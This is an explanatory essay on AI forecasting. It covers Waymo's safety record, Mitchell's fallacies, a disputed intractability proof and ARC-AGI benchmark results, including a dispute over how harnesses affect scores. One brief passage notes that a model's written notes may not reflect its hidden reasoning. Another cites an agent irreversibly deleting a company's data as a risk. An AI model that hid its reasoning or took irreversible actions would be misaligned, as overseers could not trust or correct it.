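| Waymo's own data | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

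Waymo has an interest in these results, but IIHS did its own analysis and got nearly the same figure for injuries. IIHS had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, since companies must report even minor ones. The benefit varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

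Empty cars could explain some of the reduction in injuries, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. But they can't explain most of it, because the number of crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and that number doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo. The comparisons leave out motorways and heavy snow, so they are weak evidence about driving in general.

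Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash, which matters for the long-tail argument. Its cars had 15 crashes with injuries at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers. This is the smallest improvement, perhaps because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

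Many crashes happen in ordinary situations, such as at intersections. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal American crashes and distraction in 10%, and neither affects a computer. A driverless car can therefore be much safer than people overall, and save lives, even if it handles rare situations worse than they do. Marcus was right that a single error can kill someone, but human drivers make such errors too.

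### What happens in the odd situations?

Brooks describes a rare situation on his own steep street in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of a truck, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks stood in front of the car and made it back up, but it tried twice more before it turned around. He infers that a remote worker eventually told it where to go. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned back.

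Waymo relies on people to handle some rare situations. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, for example, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The company does not say how often its cars request help. Brooks reports a belief that it happens every few miles, but gives no evidence. Waymo replies that remote staff provide extra information in difficult or rare cases, and that an independent audit found its system met the industry's definition of autonomous driving.

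Remote help works well when odd situations happen to one car at a time. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but many requested help at once. The requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections around the city.

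The cars caused traffic jams in the power cut because they stopped when they were unsure. Stopping is much safer than guessing, but like a chatbot's "I don't know", it causes problems, especially if a fire engine needs to get past. Crash statistics do not include these problems unless someone hits the stopped car. According to Brooks, Waymo also withdrew its cars from motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

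Some failures lead to recalls, which for Waymo usually mean new software. It issued one in May 2025 after cars hit gates and chains, and another that December after cars drove past stopped school buses. Each recall is evidence that testing missed a situation. But a correction reaches the whole fleet, while each new human driver has to learn to stop for school buses.

### Careful engineering or larger models?

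The critics were right that rare situations would delay driverless cars by years. It is less clear that the cars' eventual success supports Marcus's remedy, hybrid AI, though Waymo's system has some features of a hybrid. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars run only on city roads the company has already mapped. A map is an explicit record of lanes, signs and junctions, much like the databases Marcus recommends. Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar is a better sensor and involves no symbolic reasoning, so it isn't evidence for either side.

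Waymo relies heavily on large learned models. kvynlim's *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a third-party summary, describes a single "Waymo Foundation Model" behind the software that drives the car, the simulator that tests it and the program that judges its driving. Waymo has not published enough to show how much of its cars' improvement came from this model and how much from maps or hand-written rules.

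Tesla seems a natural comparison with Waymo because it relies on cameras and learned networks, without lidar or detailed maps. Its results have been much worse so far. Brooks reports at least seven accidents in its small Austin fleet by October 2025, and in summer 2026 he wrote that its taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following them. This is some evidence that cameras and learning alone were not enough. But Waymo also has more experience, having begun as a Google project in 2009, and the two companies use remote staff differently. If Tesla ran a service without supervisors and had a crash record like Waymo's, that would be strong evidence for larger learned models.

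### Is writing software like driving?

The analogy with language models is weakest where mistakes are easy to undo. A collision can't be undone, but a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, and the programmer can restore the previous version if a change makes things worse. This may be part of why coding agents became dependable enough for daily use within a few years of ChatGPT, while Waymo took 11 years to open its first public service. Regulation and the cost of building a fleet also slowed self-driving cars, so rare situations don't explain all of the difference.

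But rare situations also occur in software. Tests find only the errors that someone thought to test for, and an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its data or sends money to the wrong account may do irreversible harm. For work like that, the history of driverless cars is a better guide, and a good demonstration is weak evidence of how the system will behave over the next million attempts.

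## Do AI forecasters systematically misjudge intelligence?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) also starts from the missed promises about driverless cars, but she traces them to mistakes about the mind. She compares these promises with much older predictions that also failed. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later the mathematician Claude Shannon expected something like the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Such hopes led governments and companies to fund the field, and funding collapsed when the results disappointed them. Mitchell thinks four fallacies help keep this cycle going, and that experts still commit them.

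### Mitchell's four fallacies

One fallacy is to treat success at a single task as a step towards general intelligence, as people did with the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The warning is fair, but forecasters can't use it to tell in advance which steps lead nowhere. It applied to Deep Blue but less well to GPT-3, whose successors use the same kind of network and went on to write software and prove theorems.

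AI researchers have also tended to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed the opposite, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving have evolved over a billion years, so people do both without noticing the effort, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition.

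Events since 2021 fit Moravec's paradox quite well. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while a Waymo car kept trying to squeeze past a pallet where any human driver would have turned back. But Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT could do that passably within two years. The paradox is also awkward for sceptics, because if reasoning is only a thin layer of intelligence, machines should master mathematics and much office work fairly early.

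Mitchell's third complaint is that the names AI researchers choose can mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood anything. Mitchell extends this criticism to benchmarks. Programs had beaten people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", and headlines announced that computers read better than humans, but the programs could often get the answers from statistical shortcuts. (A simple classifier later did much the same on the causal benchmark CLadder.) This is a good reason to be careful about what a score means. It matters less for predicting the next score, because a forecast that a model will get half the questions right can be checked without knowing what the test measures.

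Finally, Mitchell disputes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine needs only enough computing power and the right software. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, once reasoned that understanding documents as people do would probably take trillions of connections, and that hardware engineers would provide the further increase of a few orders of magnitude. Mitchell cites evidence that abstract thought draws on the brain's systems for sensing and moving, and she doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from emotions, social life and common sense. Her criticism also applies to symbolic AI, since Simon and Allen Newell held that a system that manipulates symbols has all it needs for general intelligence.

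This evidence is about people, and machines may develop the same abilities in another way. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises a talk version of the paper, warns against dismissing features of the human mind as quirks, because any generally intelligent system might need some of them. That is possible, but language models without bodies have since solved open problems in mathematics, so at least that part of intelligence does not require a body.

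### Slow adoption and the radiologists

Rodney Brooks had published a similar list in 2017, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. It overlaps with Mitchell's paper on success at narrow tasks and on words for mental abilities, but adds two points about technology. One is that exponential trends stop. iPod memory roughly doubled each year up to 2007, when it reached 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone on sale that year had 256 gigabytes.

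The other is Brooks's usual point that new technology spreads more slowly after a successful demonstration than people expect. In a passage quoted on the Decision Management Community blog, he blames researchers who imagine that "the world is already digital" and that a new AI system will therefore immediately change how factories and supply chains run.

Radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and that its radiology department used over 250 AI models. Training programmes across the United States offered a record 1,208 radiology places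 in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, and American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for the field.

Hospitals adopted the software and also hired more radiologists. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as teaching and talking to patients and other doctors. Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice was about training people for the whole job, so following it would have been a bad mistake even if software eventually reads every scan.

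### The intractability proof

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, makes a much stronger claim than Mitchell or Brooks do. It claims to prove that no one can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b, and both are strings of 0s and 1s. The length of the situation is n. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

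Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the score from choosing at random, so if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, it is 1%. The margin above chance, ε(n), can be very small, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and her co-authors chose these weak requirements so that their result would also cover harder and more realistic versions of the task.

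A problem is intractable if the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, the proof connects it to one called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here one receives random examples, each a string x with a single digit y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short and fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. But suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Then one could tell them apart like this:

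1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats chance in at least one run, and if no program beats chance, it can't find one. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

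Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in a vast number of situations. They apply this to language, reasoning and perception as well as to whole minds. They also say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to name a test result that would count against their conclusion.

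*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the flaw is in step 1. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players follow the rules, for instance, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A method could learn from such data and still fail on Hirahara's strings. The proof shows that no fast method learns every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

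Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, a trivial task, is intractable.

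One possible defence of the proof is that it does restrict the data, since a computer must be able to generate it quickly. Guerzhoy attributes a version of this defence to van Rooij, and replies that the restriction still allows endless patterns no person would produce. Another defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes every pattern. But then the data should include the written working, which could make the learning much easier, just as having the key makes it easier to predict messages in a secret code.

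Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article that defends the same position, repeats the result without answering the objection. As it stands, the objection defeats the proof, but, as Guerzhoy says, it does not show that learning human cognition is feasible.

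Even if the proof were repaired, it would have little bearing on when machines will do most human work, because it concerns imitating people. Companies train reasoning models to get right answers, whether or not a person would reach them the same way.

### Errors in both directions

Nearly all of Mitchell's examples are optimistic forecasts that failed. Such examples cannot show that forecasters lean towards optimism, because they leave out the cautious forecasts that also failed.

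Some forecasts of AI progress failed badly. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and the optimism of the 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, nearly reaching the level forecast for 2025.

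In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Enthusiasts who made precise forecasts have often been too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. In the table, SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, and the last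 row uses METR's measure of task length, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the task.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 (a separate survey) | 88% | 81% |
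| OpenAI's yearly revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Longest tasks done with 80% success by the end of 2026 (experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Forecasters erred in both directions. They were much too pessimistic about mathematics and somewhat too optimistic about one coding test. The most overoptimistic forecasts, about driverless cars and radiologists, concerned when machines would take over whole jobs in the physical world. Moravec and Brooks would both have expected that difference. Forecasters who took Moravec's paradox seriously should also have given a machine better than one-in-forty odds at the Olympiad.

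In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year was probably not very well founded, but the shift doesn't prove that the new date is right.

### 2050 or 2027?

Two forecasts from 2026 show how much well-informed people now disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one from a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The other is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project.

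| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| What the AI can do | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks |
| When | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

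The AI Futures Project expects a more demanding milestone about two decades sooner than the expert panel expects its own. The gap is a little wider than the table suggests, because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that the panel's milestone would come this century. The 25% chance of its coming by 2039 applies only if it does, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20%.

The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and its short-term forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

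Lifland and his co-authors rely most on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI keeps getting better at research, it will speed up its own improvement further, and they expect it to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This argument avoids at least the simple form of Mitchell's first-step fallacy, because it assumes only that very good researchers, human or not, would find whatever is still missing, not that skill at research will grow into general intelligence.

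However, the argument depends heavily on one uncertain figure from one company. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4%. After such a large and recent miss, the model is an unreliable basis for dating the next milestone, even with corrections. Several of the simpler estimates in the update, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028, extrapolate from recent trends, which Brooks warned against in his iPod example.

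Other people have also shortened their timelines. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted that models would soon learn on the job as people do, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Most of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz also counts many sceptics.

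Cognitive scientists have not produced better dates than these. Mitchell's paper gives no probabilities. It comes closest to a forecast when it says that the cycle of AI springs and winters would probably continue, but it sets no deadline. Van Rooij's claim about the next few decades has a rough deadline, but it rests on a proof that fails.

Mitchell's closing questions have proved more useful. She asks how to judge a task's difficulty for a machine rather than for a person, and how to describe what machines do without using words for human abilities. Someone who asked Hinton the first question in 2016 might have distinguished reading scans from doing a radiologist's whole job. The same question applies to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which extends from AI research, where a computer can run many of the experiments, to virtually everything that top experts do.

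## How did the critics respond to reasoning models and the ARC-AGI results?

In 2019, François Chollet proposed an answer to the question Mitchell would ask two years later, of how to judge a task's difficulty for a machine. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce it. A chess program that has played millions of games is very good at chess, but a person who plays decently after a few weeks has learned far more efficiently. A fair test of their intelligence needs tasks that neither the person nor the program has practised.

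Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to provide such tasks. It has 1,000 puzzles, of which he published 800 and kept the rest for testing (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver works out the rule from a few example pairs and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so knowledge from books should hardly help.

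*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle in which each grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. In the answer, each row is a single colour, which depends on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The solver has to work out this rule by comparing solved examples, then apply it to a new grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

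### From puzzles to games

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years, while simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules could solve up to half of them. In 2025, ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the format but was designed to resist such brute force. Ordinary people solve 60% of its puzzles on average, and at least two people solved each one within two attempts.

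ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no goal. It has to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with the number needed by people playing for the first time. A model that finishes a level only after many random actions gets little credit, and a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

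| Date | System | Test | Score | Setting and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 6 samples per puzzle, $26 each puzzle |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | 1,024 samples, $4,560 each puzzle |
| April 2025 | o3 (as released) | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | Medium reasoning effort |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 each puzzle |
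| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 (public puzzles) | 75% | Added harness, under $8 each puzzle |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness, $26,098 in total |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Harness that keeps its reasoning, $18,817 in total |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's system | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Offline |
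| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% | Standard harness |

Scores fell almost to zero with each new version of the benchmark and recovered faster each time. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reports that o3's higher settings mostly timed out or failed to respond. The 75% score eight months later came from the start-up Poetiq, which wrapped its own prompts and code around OpenAI's model, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed the 85% mark for its Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the winning score of 91.25%.

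### Chollet and Marcus on o3

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better on ARC-AGI than GPT-4o in 2024. Its successor, o3, did so well that Chollet changed his assessment of the field. He had a preview version of o3 tested on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published. In the expensive setting, it generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

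In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra computation. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs that can retrieve one to fit a familiar problem but can't combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar one. He guessed that o3 created new programs by searching through many possible chains of thought, with another model evaluating which were promising. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating.

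Chollet concluded that scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 is not enough and that further progress depends on new ideas. The scores fit this well. GPT models had gained five percentage points in four years of rapid growth, and then a new kind of training added more than 70 points within months. Chollet also wrote that "architecture is everything", but nothing he reported shows that o3 was a different kind of network rather than one trained and run differently. The result therefore supports the claim that scaling alone is insufficient, but it is evidence against the claim that deep learning was slowing down.

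The result was also a smaller advance over other research than the headline scores suggested. The best single entry in the foundation's 2024 competition had reached 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), and Chollet said that a large combination of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private puzzles.

Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even in the expensive setting, it failed on about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward. He expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The version OpenAI released scored about 3%, though OpenAI confirmed this was not the model Chollet had tested.

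Marcus responded the day after the announcement in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive" but pointed out that OpenAI had shown the model only on mathematics, code and IQ-style puzzles, where a developer can generate practice problems in advance. Nobody outside the company had been able to try it on anything else. He also doubted that a system 1,000 times more expensive than an average person made economic sense. That objection was out of date a year later, when GPT-5.2 was solving three-quarters of a harder set of puzzles for less than $8 each.

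Marcus's more serious complaint, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, was that viewers of OpenAI's announcement would have thought o3 took the test without practice. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles, which Marcus accepted was allowed. The test puzzles had new rules, so o3 could not have just memorised their answers. But under Chollet's definition, practice also has to be measured, and a person needs only a few examples to understand what an ARC puzzle is. Marcus and others wanted to see the score of a version without this training. Chollet agreed that this would have been the best experiment, but OpenAI had not provided the model for it.

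Brenden Lake, whose SCAN commands had exposed the weaknesses of earlier networks, objected to the name ARC-AGI, since passing a puzzle test does not amount to AGI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote that the difficulty of replicating the ARC result "speaks volumes". This was a fair criticism of how OpenAI had presented the product, but the difficulty is weak evidence against the result, because ARC Prize had run the test on its own unpublished puzzles and OpenAI released a different model from the one tested.

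### The harness dispute

Reasoning models also did badly at first on the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that the score was so low, because the same model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

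OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. It explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it.

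Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running the program. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games in each case.

| Harness | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
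| Zeng and colleagues' | 95.35% |

The last figure is somewhat generous, because they reran the model at higher reasoning effort on any game where it scored below 80 and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. Even so, one model went from failing the test to a nearly perfect score with no change to its weights.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same set-up for every model, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. If each company chose its own harness, some of the differences in score would come from the engineers who wrote the harness rather than from the model. An elaborate harness can also contain strategies that the model would not have found by itself. OpenAI had already answered part of this objection by arguing that every test measures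 a model together with its settings, and that deleting the model's reasoning is also a choice.

OpenAI has the better argument on memory. People who play an unfamiliar game remember why they made their last move, so a test that denies a machine this memory is a strange way to compare the two. OpenAI's settings contained no advice about the games and are the ones its customers already use. The foundation is more convincing in objecting to programs like the one by Zeng and colleagues, because the program's design supplies a good part of the method.

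OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score only 48%. This is consistent with ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games, which means only that at least one person has solved each game. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and ordinary people was therefore much smaller than comparing 7.8% with 100% suggests.

By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, and for a "provider adapter", which preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long games.

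| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the standard harness, more reasoning improved performance a great deal and reduced the cost, since the model wasted fewer actions. With the adapter, it made almost no difference. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. A model apparently needs less reasoning before each move when it retains what it has already worked out.

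Constantin rightly objects to the comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But the article's title goes too far, because the newer model was far more capable with either kind of harness. The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months with the standard harness. It rose from 38.3% to 99.9% with harnesses that keep the model's reasoning, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was playing the public games, on which it did better.

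The gap between harnesses remained in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above both on standard scores.

### The notes Astra kept

ARC Prize was most interested in how Astra played. Each frame of a game consists of 4,096 numbers, which the model reduced to a few symbols. One of its notes, from a game labelled s5i5, begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". In a post that Marcus reproduced, ARC Prize explained that this records the current level, the direction a hub points and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also wrote down which control carried out each operation, so it could plan a series of moves in shorthand instead of redrawing the whole grid after every step.

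According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the notes in a small language it had developed for itself, stating how the game works as logical rules. The notes seem to have made Astra efficient, because it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Earlier experiments found that the text a model writes is a poor guide to how it reaches an answer. That concern is weaker here because, with the standard harness, a model depends on its notes to carry what it has learned from one move to the next. But Astra did even better when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't read, so the notes are probably only part of the explanation.

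Marcus accepted them as symbolic world models, though whether that makes Astra a neurosymbolic system depends on how one defines the term. He was less willing to accept Greg Brockman's claims that the model was AGI, and expected it to do best in fields where a program can check the answers. The same model also did well at simulated causal experiments and at NetHack, which partly answers his question about robustness. But these were closed worlds with fixed rules too, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would do in a hospital or a law firm.

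### Do the models find the intended rule?

Melanie Mitchell's group asked whether models that solve such puzzles understand them as people do. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, and several rules may fit them. In a 2025 study, Beger and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler set that tests basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each model had to give an answer and state its rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. They compared the results with answers people had given in an earlier study.

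In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a picture. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two. The colour numbers are only a code for presenting the grid as text. The rule happened to fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude listed the numbers that appeared least often and chose the second smallest, which was correct.

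With text input and a medium reasoning budget, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. When o3 could also run Python code, it solved 75.6%, and about 27% of those correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

The difference is less certain than these two numbers suggest. For about 19% of their correct answers, people gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. If all of these answers had relied on shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but nobody knows how many did. People also saw coloured pictures while the models received numbers, and people might well notice numerical patterns if they were shown a table of numbers instead. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested this. Their examples are still good evidence that a correct answer can come from a rule that would fail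 on the next grid.

When the models received pictures, by contrast, their scores understated their ability to abstract. With Python tools, o3 got only 29.2% of the answers right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often understood what to do but failed to draw the result.

A year later Mitchell's group tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* requires a model to use each rule in five ways:

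- write a program that carries out the rule
- tell correct examples from incorrect ones
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid

The models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. They passed all five on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

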